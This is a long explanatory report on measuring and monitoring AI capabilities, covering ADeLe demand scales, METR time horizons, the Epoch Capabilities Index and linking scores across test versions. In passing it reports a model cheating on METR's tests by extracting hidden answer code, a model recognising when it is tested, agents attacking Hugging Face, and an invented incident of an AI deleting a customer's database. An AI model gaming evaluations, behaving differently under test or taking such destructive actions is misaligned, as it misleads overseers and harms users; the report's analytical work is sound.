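Zhou and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and found that compilers can't safely sort existing results by the ability in each benchmark's name. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions' demand levels for that ability averaged at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1, and they wanted unrelated demands to average below 2. No benchmark did well on both counts. MedCalcBench, supposedly a test of medical calculation, depended mostly on whether a model could scan the supplied information carefully. The criteria are a little harsh, since a test made up entirely of very hard logic problems would fail for lack of spread, but the finding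 about MedCalcBench doesn't depend on that requirement.

Building a profile with ADeLe starts with GPT-4o assigning each of 16,108 questions a level from 0 to 5 on all 18 scales. Five of the study's authors checked these levels on 900 questions, with three people rating each question. On an index of agreement where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good, the human raters averaged 0.83 with one another. Agreement between GPT-4o and the levels they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86.

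The model under test then answers the questions. To measure its knowledge of natural science, for instance, the researchers drop every question that demands more of some other ability than of natural science, since a failure there might be due to the other demand. They work out the success rate at each remaining level and fit an S-shaped curve:

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here p is the chance of success, d is the demand level, k is how steeply success falls as demands rise, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, p is 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level 4 questions right.

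The study's preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gives an example. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, answered 62% of 3,785 natural science questions correctly, and its ability on the curve was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of the 699 hardest questions would lower the model's average to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

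The method is weaker at the top of the scale. The battery has few good questions at level 5 or above, so the method fixes the curve at zero success at level 20 and gives that point half the total weight. Ability estimates above 5, where the strongest models are most likely to fall, are therefore extrapolations, and a different anchor would presumably change them.

A finished profile can help explain puzzling scores. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2, 1 and 0 in those abilities. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5. On GPQA it scored 59.1%, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH, although GPQA demands less reasoning.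 Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPQA also requiring a lot of scientific knowledge.

Predicting results in advance is a stronger test of the demand levels. For each of the 15 models, the researchers trained a statistical predictor on that model's past successes and failures, using only the 18 demand levels and a figure for how hard the answer was to guess. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

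The predictor's average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had never seen, and 0.75 on unseen benchmarks. A language model that the researchers trained to predict results from the question text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The predicted chances were also about right on average, with a typical error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

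These results are good for such a simple predictor, but on a new benchmark it would still put about one pair in four in the wrong order. That is good enough for sending hard questions to a stronger model, but not for trusting a single important answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, and most of the leading models of 2026 are reasoning models.

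The predictor never uses the 18 ability ratings. It learns directly from the demand levels and the model's record, so its accuracy is much better evidence for the demand levels than for the ability profile. The ADeLe Team describes prediction as matching the demand and ability profiles, which makes the ability profile sound better tested than it is.

The same team objects that the OECD's levels come from experts rather than experiments, but concedes that the OECD's approach is simpler and may suit policymakers. Expert judgement can also cover robots and social behaviour, for which ADeLe has few or no questions.

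### Two systems with the same average

Suppose Heron has a rival, Egret, and both take the same five tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Heron | Egret |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | 95% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 95% | 72% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 90% | 68% |
| Finding facts in long documents | 60% | 70% |
| Remembering instructions from earlier sessions | 10% | 70% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **70%** |

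An engineering firm wants a system to check calculations. The job requires the first three abilities, one after another, and a mistake at any point ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, Heron succeeds in about 81% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90) and Egret in about 34%. An insurer wants a system to follow a claim over several months, which requires all five abilities. Heron's success rate falls to about 5% and Egret's to about 17%.

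Both buyers would conclude from the averages that the systems were interchangeable. The firm could lose more than half the successes it might have had, and the insurer would miss that neither system is fit for the job. An official worried about misuse would miss that Heron's 95% for scientific knowledge is a reason to test it further in chemistry and biology. Single-number indices, which combine many tests into one score, hide the same differences.

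Real mistakes are rarely independent, so the percentages for whole jobs are only rough. The table also doesn't show that Heron is better at mathematics than at finding facts in documents, because the mathematics test may simply have been easier. Comparing the two systems' scores on the same test is safer than comparing one system's scores on two tests, unless the tests share a scale like ADeLe's.

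### Threshold status as a baseline

When developers release a model, they often publish a different kind of baseline in a system card, a report on testing and safeguards that states whether the model has reached particular capability thresholds. This status stands until the developer revises it, and decisions about safeguards and access may depend on it.

Suppose Heron's developer has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can help people who have basic technical training make a known weapon, and the second if it can help an expert team devise a new one. According to the system card, Heron has reached the first threshold but not the second.

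Whether a model has reached a developer's threshold is more useful than a biology score for deciding which safeguards to require, but it is a very coarse description of ability. "Not reached" could apply to a model that is useless to experts or to one that saves them months of work but still falls just short of the threshold. Two successive models can have the same status even if the second is far more capable. "Reached" is ambiguous too, because a developer that can't rule out an ability may apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution, in which case the status reflects the developer's caution as well as the test results.

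A developer can also change a model's threshold status without changing the model, by rewriting the threshold or testing more thoroughly. Compilers who include a threshold status in a profile should therefore copy the threshold's exact wording and date, and list the evidence separately, including whether the safeguards were on and which groups the testers compared. Nobody can safely let an expert team build a new weapon with Heron's help, so the second finding has to rest on partial tests and expert opinion. If those experts thought that Heron would help a well-equipped team, compilers should report that in the profile even though the developer judged the threshold not reached.

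### Stating gaps and marking old ratings

A separate grade for the strength of the evidence would help readers interpret each rating, because a rating based on a few examples can look as firm as one based on a thousand tests. The OECD gave both language and creativity a 3, although it had thousands of tests to draw on for language and found no comprehensive benchmark for creativity. Where there is too little evidence for any rating, compilers should leave the entry blank and give the reason, because the lack of a suitable test and a developer's failure to provide access call for different remedies.

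The date of the evidence matters more than the date of publication. The OECD released its indicators on June 3, 2025, about seven months after finalising the ratings. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the next edition will rate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The team made updating the indicators a priority for 2026, but the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, still listed no new edition in June 2026.

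People still use the old edition. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), a working paper from May, compares AI's levels in the nine domains with what occupations require, and concludes that "current AI capabilities" come closest to routine information processing and administrative work. Without a newer edition, "current" presumably means November 2024. The ranking of occupations may well still hold after 18 months, but the size of the gaps between AI's levels and job requirements is much less certain.

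How a rating ages depends on what it describes. A rating of one fixed version of Heron, tested with a fixed harness and budget, remains true of that version. It becomes less useful as people stop using the version, and a better harness may reveal that it was too low. A rating of the best AI in a domain can become outdated with any release. Since the best system is seldom withdrawn without a comparable replacement, such a rating gradually turns into a lower bound. An updated entry for the OECD's problem-solving domain might read:

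> Problem solving is rated level 2, based on evidence up to November 2024. It has not been rated since, so the rating does not cover later reasoning models, including o3 and R1. The present level may be higher and is unlikely to be lower. The rating is not suitable for decisions about current systems without new tests.

This is more honest than raising the level on a guess, and more useful than deleting it. A profile also needs a revision date for each area, because ratings go out of date much faster in some areas than in others. It needs a short list of events that would bring that date forward, such as a major release or the discovery of faulty test questions. When compilers change a rating, they should keep the old one beside it and give the reason, since a rating can rise from 2 to 3 either because the scale was rewritten or because systems improved.

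## Keeping the current picture up to date

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. A profile finished in September and due for revision in March would miss the newer model, so current monitoring has to cover the months in between. Much of the monitoring record turns out not to matter, so each entry needs enough detail for someone to judge its importance later.

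### What goes into the record

Costa's audit is based on a record of this kind, with 144 events up to August 12, 2026. There are 62 model releases and 62 benchmark results. The other 20 events include corrections, changes of method, field experiments and findings of contamination (test material in a model's training data). Every substantive figure has a source and a grade for the strength of the evidence. Costa also lists four systems released before the cutoff that are missing from the record, so that readers don't assume it is complete.

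A few weeks of a record on Heron might look like this. The entries and grades are both invented. A is an independent result that a second team has repeated, B is a first-hand result with its conditions published, C is a first-hand claim without published conditions, and D is a second-hand report.

| Happened | Published | Kind | Entry | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 6 | Oct 6 | release | new harness, 68% on hour-long faults | developer | C |
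| Oct 7 | Oct 7 | correction | 12 of 100 tasks withdrawn, 68% becomes 67% | benchmark's maintainers | B |
| Sep 14 | Oct 9 | incident | Heron deleted a customer's database during a repair | newspaper | D |
| Aug to Sep | Oct 15 | field result | programmers accepted 41% of Heron's repairs | a customer | C |
| before June | Oct 20 | contamination | 9 test faults turned up in Heron's training data | outside researchers | B |

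The correction has its own row, and the old figure of 68% stays in the record, so anyone who relied on that figure on October 6 can see what they knew at the time.

The record needs both the date an event happened and the date it became known, because news often arrives late. AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own, using tools) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13, 2026. OpenAI found only on July 20 that the agents were probably its own, so an assessment from July 15 could reasonably have left OpenAI out.

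Monitors should grade individual claims rather than outlets. For example, an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a useful caveat from OpenAI about its own data, but wrongly blames Hugging Face's own agents for a break-in at Hugging Face's platform. A monitor who gave the whole article one grade would have to either discard the caveat or accept the error.

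### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the figures in Costa's record come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Its main measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

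METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one attempt of an hour and one of four hours average to two hours. If METR has no usable timing, it uses an estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the original suite of 170 tasks had human timings for only 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more.

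The model then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes results, describes the routine. Staff choose a harness using a small set of practice tasks, then start six runs of each task in the main set. They check whether the model had enough tokens, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. This takes at least one to two weeks per model. METR skips some models entirely, so a missing score is not evidence of how capable a model is. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for example, had no score in an August 2026 copy of the page.

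Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and it simplifies to:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that ADeLe uses, with the logarithm of task length in place of the demand level. Fitting finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen near-identical tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

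Once METR has h and β, it can calculate the horizon for any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### Working the numbers for Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the slope. At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), and therefore

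β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With that slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. For a one-hour task, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + (60/289)^0.585), or about 71%. For an eight-hour task, it is about 43%. These percentages come from the fitted curve, not from counting successes on tasks of those lengths.

METR calculates its uncertainty intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the answers form the interval. For Opus 4.5 it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The table shows what the two ends would imply if the slope stayed at 0.585. (In the bootstrap it varies too, so the last two columns are only rough.)

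| Task length | Success, best estimate | If the horizon is 1 h 49 min | If the horizon is 20 h 25 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 69% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 59% | 85% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 36% | 70% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 30% | 63% |

The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which can't sensibly describe a model that wrote working software. The formula is therefore unreliable far from the data.

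The original figures also contain an error. Until March 3, 2026, METR's fitting program penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. For strong models this raised the 50% horizon, by up to 20% in some cases, and it generally lowered the 80% horizon. A corrected slope for Opus 4.5 would presumably be somewhat above 0.585. (METR's newer suite, before the same correction, gave the model 5 hours 20 minutes.)

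### What the horizon leaves out

Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours measures how long a task would take a human, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The most common misreading is that the model can work alone for that long. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), a January note by one of the measure's main creators, discusses this and other misreadings. The note's author has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

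The 71% figure for one-hour tasks is an average, so the chance of success on a particular task may be higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also a narrow sample. METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and the January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at about two minutes. Even the software tasks are narrow, because they come with clear instructions and a program that scores the answer. The people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new hire's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

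The human times are noisy. METR's March analysis found that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks probably rank as longest partly because someone overestimated their length, which would raise the best models' horizons.

The shape of the curve can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6, the next model in the series, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

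*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems with more flexible curves. It finds that tasks get harder for AI as the time they take humans increases, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within this range, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon a long way, so it deserves even less weight than the model's 50% horizon.

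The measure is still useful, because horizons have grown so much over the years that errors of a factor of two hardly obscure the overall rise. But those errors matter a great deal when judging whether this month's model beats last month's.

### When to test again

A monitoring record sometimes has to state that we no longer know what a model can do, so it can't just list other people's results. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to set trigger points for evaluations between full assessments, based on factors such as time, computing power or users' access.

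The release of a new model is the obvious reason to update the picture. In the assessment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and annotates in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that threshold. Sol, launched alongside it, fell short. Some of the biology results slipped slightly, and OpenAI changed how the models refuse dangerous requests after finding them easier to trick. Carrying over old scores could therefore have been wrong in either direction. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so testers have to consider whether its scores are comparable to its predecessor's.

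A model should be retested when its harness changes, even if the change wasn't meant to affect results. In early 2026 METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, a public framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better in the old software, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. McFadyen and colleagues' experiments showed that raising the inference budget can have a similar effect. A large price cut is therefore also a reason to retest, because it lets ordinary users afford runs that only a laboratory would have paid for before.

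Elapsed time matters because developers keep working between public releases. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached its own threshold of speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company examining that claim. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

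That does not quite contradict the August finding. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so the part that counts towards Anthropic's threshold may still have been under two. But the August finding of "not reached" was clearly too old to rely on by November. The data included three unreleased models better than any the public had seen, which a schedule based on public releases would have missed.

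An incident should also prompt a new test, because it may reveal an ability that no test covered. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a profile's compilers could usefully check whether their cybersecurity entry would have led readers to expect it. If not, they should add a new task to the test suite as well as record a new score.

Running the full tests after every trigger would cost too much. For a minor change, testers can first rerun a few dozen tasks from the old suite, but thirty tasks will reveal only a large difference in performance, so finding no difference is weak evidence that capabilities have stayed the same.

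### Evidence from deployment

Benchmarks are at best a proxy for real work, and companies have begun to publish figures on the work itself. Costa, citing NIST's 2026 report on the challenges of monitoring deployed systems (AI 800-4), treats monitoring after release as a form of measurement in its own right. Little such monitoring exists so far, and Costa's record includes only four field experiments.

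OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how well the company's coding agents did on its internal research tasks. Between March and October, the estimated share they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

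These numbers are hard to interpret because employees choose what to delegate, and ixbt.com relayed the caveat that they may change the mix of tasks as models improve. If success rates stay at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for coding tasks, an even mix averages 52%. If staff learn what the agents are good at and delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average rises to about 66% with no change in the agents. Staff who trust the agents may also give them harder work, which would hide real progress. Publishing the rate for each kind of task, as OpenAI did for some, removes part of this problem.

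Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data discredit METR's chart and the forecasts built on it. He has a point about the size of the gap. On METR's suite, Opus 4.6 reached 50% on tasks of about 12 hours in February, while OpenAI's agents in October were still just under 50% on real tasks of two to four hours. But "wrong" seems too strong. METR has long reported that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it never claimed that its chart covers a research department's daily work, so the error is in reading the chart that way.

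Newer test results are consistent with Naam. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark scores. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), also covers tasks that a program cannot score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

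Surveys of users are weaker evidence than either. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents put little effort into them and because one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Using Anthropic's own index of test results, METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times.

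Companies also control what outsiders can see of deployment. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A monitor should therefore treat the 80% attributed to AI as the judgement of a competent team, which is weaker evidence than a result others can check.

### Deciding whether a new result matters

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. A monitor could decide whether a profile should now rank Astra first for such work as follows.

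1. **Find out what was compared.** IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives conditions that a headline would omit. Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covers 122 tasks, but Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had stepped in.

2. **Work out how much those differences could matter.** Even if Fable had earned full marks on all nine missing tasks, it would have caught up only if its average on the other 113 was about 25% or lower. The missing tasks alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap unless scores on this test are very low.

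3. **Compare the gap with chance.** The best method is to look at the difference between the two systems task by task. If those differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, 113 tasks give a 95% interval of plus or minus 7.4 points, and a gap of 5.5 could easily be luck. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the interval is plus or minus 4.6 and the gap is probably real. Without the results for each task, nobody can tell which applies.

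4. **Count the results that were not news.** Someone who watches 20 unrelated scores, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. A surprising score that came out of a wide search needs a rerun before anyone acts on it.

5. **Look for a different test by different people.** Another result from the same benchmark shares its faults. OpenAI has an interest in this comparison, so an independent test of both models would count for more than a second OpenAI benchmark.

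6. **Ask which entry or decision would change.** A buyer might care little about 5.5 points and a lot about a twentyfold difference in cost, which is far too large for sampling error in the scores to explain. The cost claim is then the one to verify first.

On this evidence, the ranking should stay as it is, with a note that OpenAI claims a small lead and a very large saving.

Opus 4.6 is a harder case because its result came from an independent group and looked dramatic. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR dropped the tasks whose text is public, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Contamination is one possible explanation, but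 Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for the drop. Those were a handful of problems about optimising AI code, which Opus 4.6 does seem unusually good at. Its success rate on one of them was 100%, up from zero for its predecessor.

Sometimes the scoring itself is difficult. METR (2026) reported in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its standard harness, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. The entry should also note, next to the score, that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication.

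For Opus 4.6, the new result does change the profile, though by less than the headline suggests. A fair entry would be:

As of March 2026, Opus 4.6 has the longest 50% time horizon METR has measured on software tasks. The best estimate is 12 hours, and reasonable alternative analyses give about 7 hours. Opus 4.6 is probably better than GPT-5.2, but the evidence does not show that it can handle tasks twice as long as GPT-5.2 can. It should be tested again when the suite has more long tasks.

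## Comparing scores when tests and versions change

When METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by about half an hour, although the model had not changed. Anyone who compared the new figure with an older model's score from the previous suite would have counted the extra half hour as progress.

Over a few weeks, a monitor can usually compare systems on one version of one test. Over several years that rarely works, because maintainers correct their tests and the tests become too easy for the best systems. Few systems from 2023 have scores on the tests that separate the systems of 2026. An analyst then has to link the scores, which means putting results from two tests, or from two versions of one test, on a common scale. Linking requires that some systems have taken both tests or that the tests share some questions.

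### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a linked scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives its size as 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a system's score rises roughly in line with its ability, except that it stays near 0% when the test is much too hard and near 100% when the test is much too easy. An S-shaped curve behaves this way:

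score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. ADeLe and METR fit the same curve to difficulties they already have, but here the analyst has only the scores and must estimate abilities and difficulties together.

The slope depends on how widely the tasks within a test vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. If a system improves from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%) and by 47 on ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%). Raw gains on different tests are therefore a poor guide to which system improved more.

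Scores alone can't determine the scale. If an analyst adds 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope changes nothing either. The analyst therefore has to fix two values arbitrarily. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch instead sets the abilities of two systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

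### A fit with two tests and three systems

The formula is easier to use by hand in this form:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Suppose Heron, its rival Egret and a newer system called Stork have these invented scores.

| System | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Egret | 50% | not tested |
| Heron | 88% | 27% |
| Stork | not tested | 73% |

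Stork's 73% on the new test is lower than Heron's 88% on the old one, but Heron took both tests, so its scores can be used to link them. This example assumes for now that both slopes are 1 and sets the old test's difficulty at 0. Egret's 50% on the old test then means an ability of 0. Heron's 88% has log odds of about 2, so its ability is 2. On the new test Heron's log odds are about −1, so that test's difficulty is one unit above Heron's ability, at 3. Stork's log odds there are about 1, so its ability is 4. If the index fixes Egret at 130 and Heron at 150, each unit is worth 10 points and Stork gets 170.

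The curve also predicts the missing scores. Egret should get about 5% on the new test, and Stork about 98% on the old one.

Somebody later runs Egret on the new test, and it scores 12%. There are now enough scores to estimate the test's slope instead of assuming it. Egret and Heron are two units apart in ability, but their log odds on the new test, −2 and −1, are only one apart, so the slope is 0.5. With that slope, the test's difficulty becomes 4 and Stork's ability becomes 6, or 190 on the index, which is 20 points higher than before even though nobody has retested Stork.

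Then a fourth system, Crane, scores 62% on the new test. Its ability on the revised scale is about 5, which converts to 180 points. A reader who still had Stork's old figure of 170 would put Crane 10 points ahead, although Crane scored lower on the only test both took. Readers should never subtract a score in one edition of an index from a score in another.

### How far real refits move old scores

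The toy case exaggerates the problem because one new result makes up a fifth of its data. Ho and colleagues estimated about 250 quantities from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. No set of values reproduces that many scores exactly, so they chose the values that minimized the squared errors plus a mild penalty on large values. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch warns that values may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed.

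The table below shows how slight the changes are. In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and this difference of 0.84 corresponds to 20 index points. The middle column converts other systems' abilities to index points at the same rate, and the last column comes from a table Epoch AI had online in September 2026.

| System | 2025 paper, converted | September 2026 |
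|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

Most of these scores moved by about a point, but Opus 4 gained enough to overtake o1. Refitting is probably not the only cause, since Epoch AI also added benchmarks and now uses a model's best score on each benchmark across all reasoning settings. An older edition listed settings separately and gave GPT-5 nano 138.8 on "high", compared with 141.1 in September.

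The definition of an anchor can change too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the system at 150 was originally GPT-5 on its "medium" setting. If GPT-5's best scores would have put it at 152 on that scale, redefining that level as 150 shrinks every gap on the index by about 9%.

GPT-4's score shows how hard it can be to trace a figure afterwards. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, reports that the best score rose from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch's September table has 126.2 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 121.9 for the June 2023 version. So the 122 may come from a later refit, or it may be the June version's score with the wrong label. The rise of 52 points is sound only if both figures come from the same edition and the label is right. Replacing the 122 with Epoch's 126.2 would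 mix a September figure with a November one.

Uncertainty also grows with distance from the anchors. In September, the 90% interval was about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is almost level with GPT-5. It was about 9 points wide for the original GPT-4 and about 6 for Claude Fable 5, which was then at the top of the index. The anchors have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores by definition.

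*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page about the method, describes Anthropic's separately fitted version of the index as combining internal and external benchmarks. A point on Anthropic's scale does not necessarily equal a point on Epoch's.

### Linking METR's two suites

Costa took the seven systems that have time horizons on both of METR's suites, 1.0 and 1.1, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

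log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If b is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and growth rates don't change. Costa estimates b at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so the new suite seems to widen the relative gaps between systems. Two systems whose horizons differ by a factor of 4 on the old suite would differ by a factor of about 5.3 on the new one.

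The stretch shortens doubling times. One doubling on the old scale counts as 1.206 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of 207 days becomes 207/1.206, or about 172 days. At the ends of Costa's interval, it would be 203 or 149 days. A plot that used old-suite horizons up to 2025 and new-suite horizons after that would show progress speeding up, even if the systems had improved at a constant rate.

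This is a single-author preprint with a very small sample of seven systems. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. METR changed its testing software around the same time as its tasks, so the slope may reflect both changes. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, when they are far from it. Errors of that kind usually flatten a fitted line, so the true slope may be steeper.

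If the true slope is 1.206, a comparison with seven systems has only about a 63% chance of detecting that it differs from 1. By Costa's calculation, detecting a 10% change of scale would take 31 shared systems for this pair of tests and 23 for MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Both calculations assume that the additional systems are as noisy and as spread out in ability as the present ones. Doubling the range of abilities among the shared systems narrows the uncertainty in the slope as much as quadrupling their number.

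For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two sets of academic multiple-choice questions, the answer also depends on whether scores are expressed in log odds or percentages. Across six shared systems, the slope is 0.976 in log odds but 1.312 in percentages. A difference like this is expected when one test is harder than the other. If a system's odds of success double on both tests, its score might rise from 80% to 89% on the easier test and from 50% to 67% on the harder one. These gains are equal in log odds, but the second is almost twice as large in percentage points. The log-odds result doesn't prove that the tests measure the same thing, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. With six systems, the comparison could also easily have missed a modest difference in scale.

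### Repaired and retired tests

Epoch found errors in 43% of the easier FrontierMath problems (Tiers 1 to 3) and in 40% of the hardest (Tier 4), and published a corrected set in June 2026. Some older models have scores only on the first version. For those, Epoch divides the score by the highest one possible. If 40% of the Tier 4 problems are faulty, a perfect system gets 60%, so an old score of 30% becomes 50%. (Epoch makes a similar adjustment for guessing at the bottom of the scale, so 25% on a four-option test counts as zero.)

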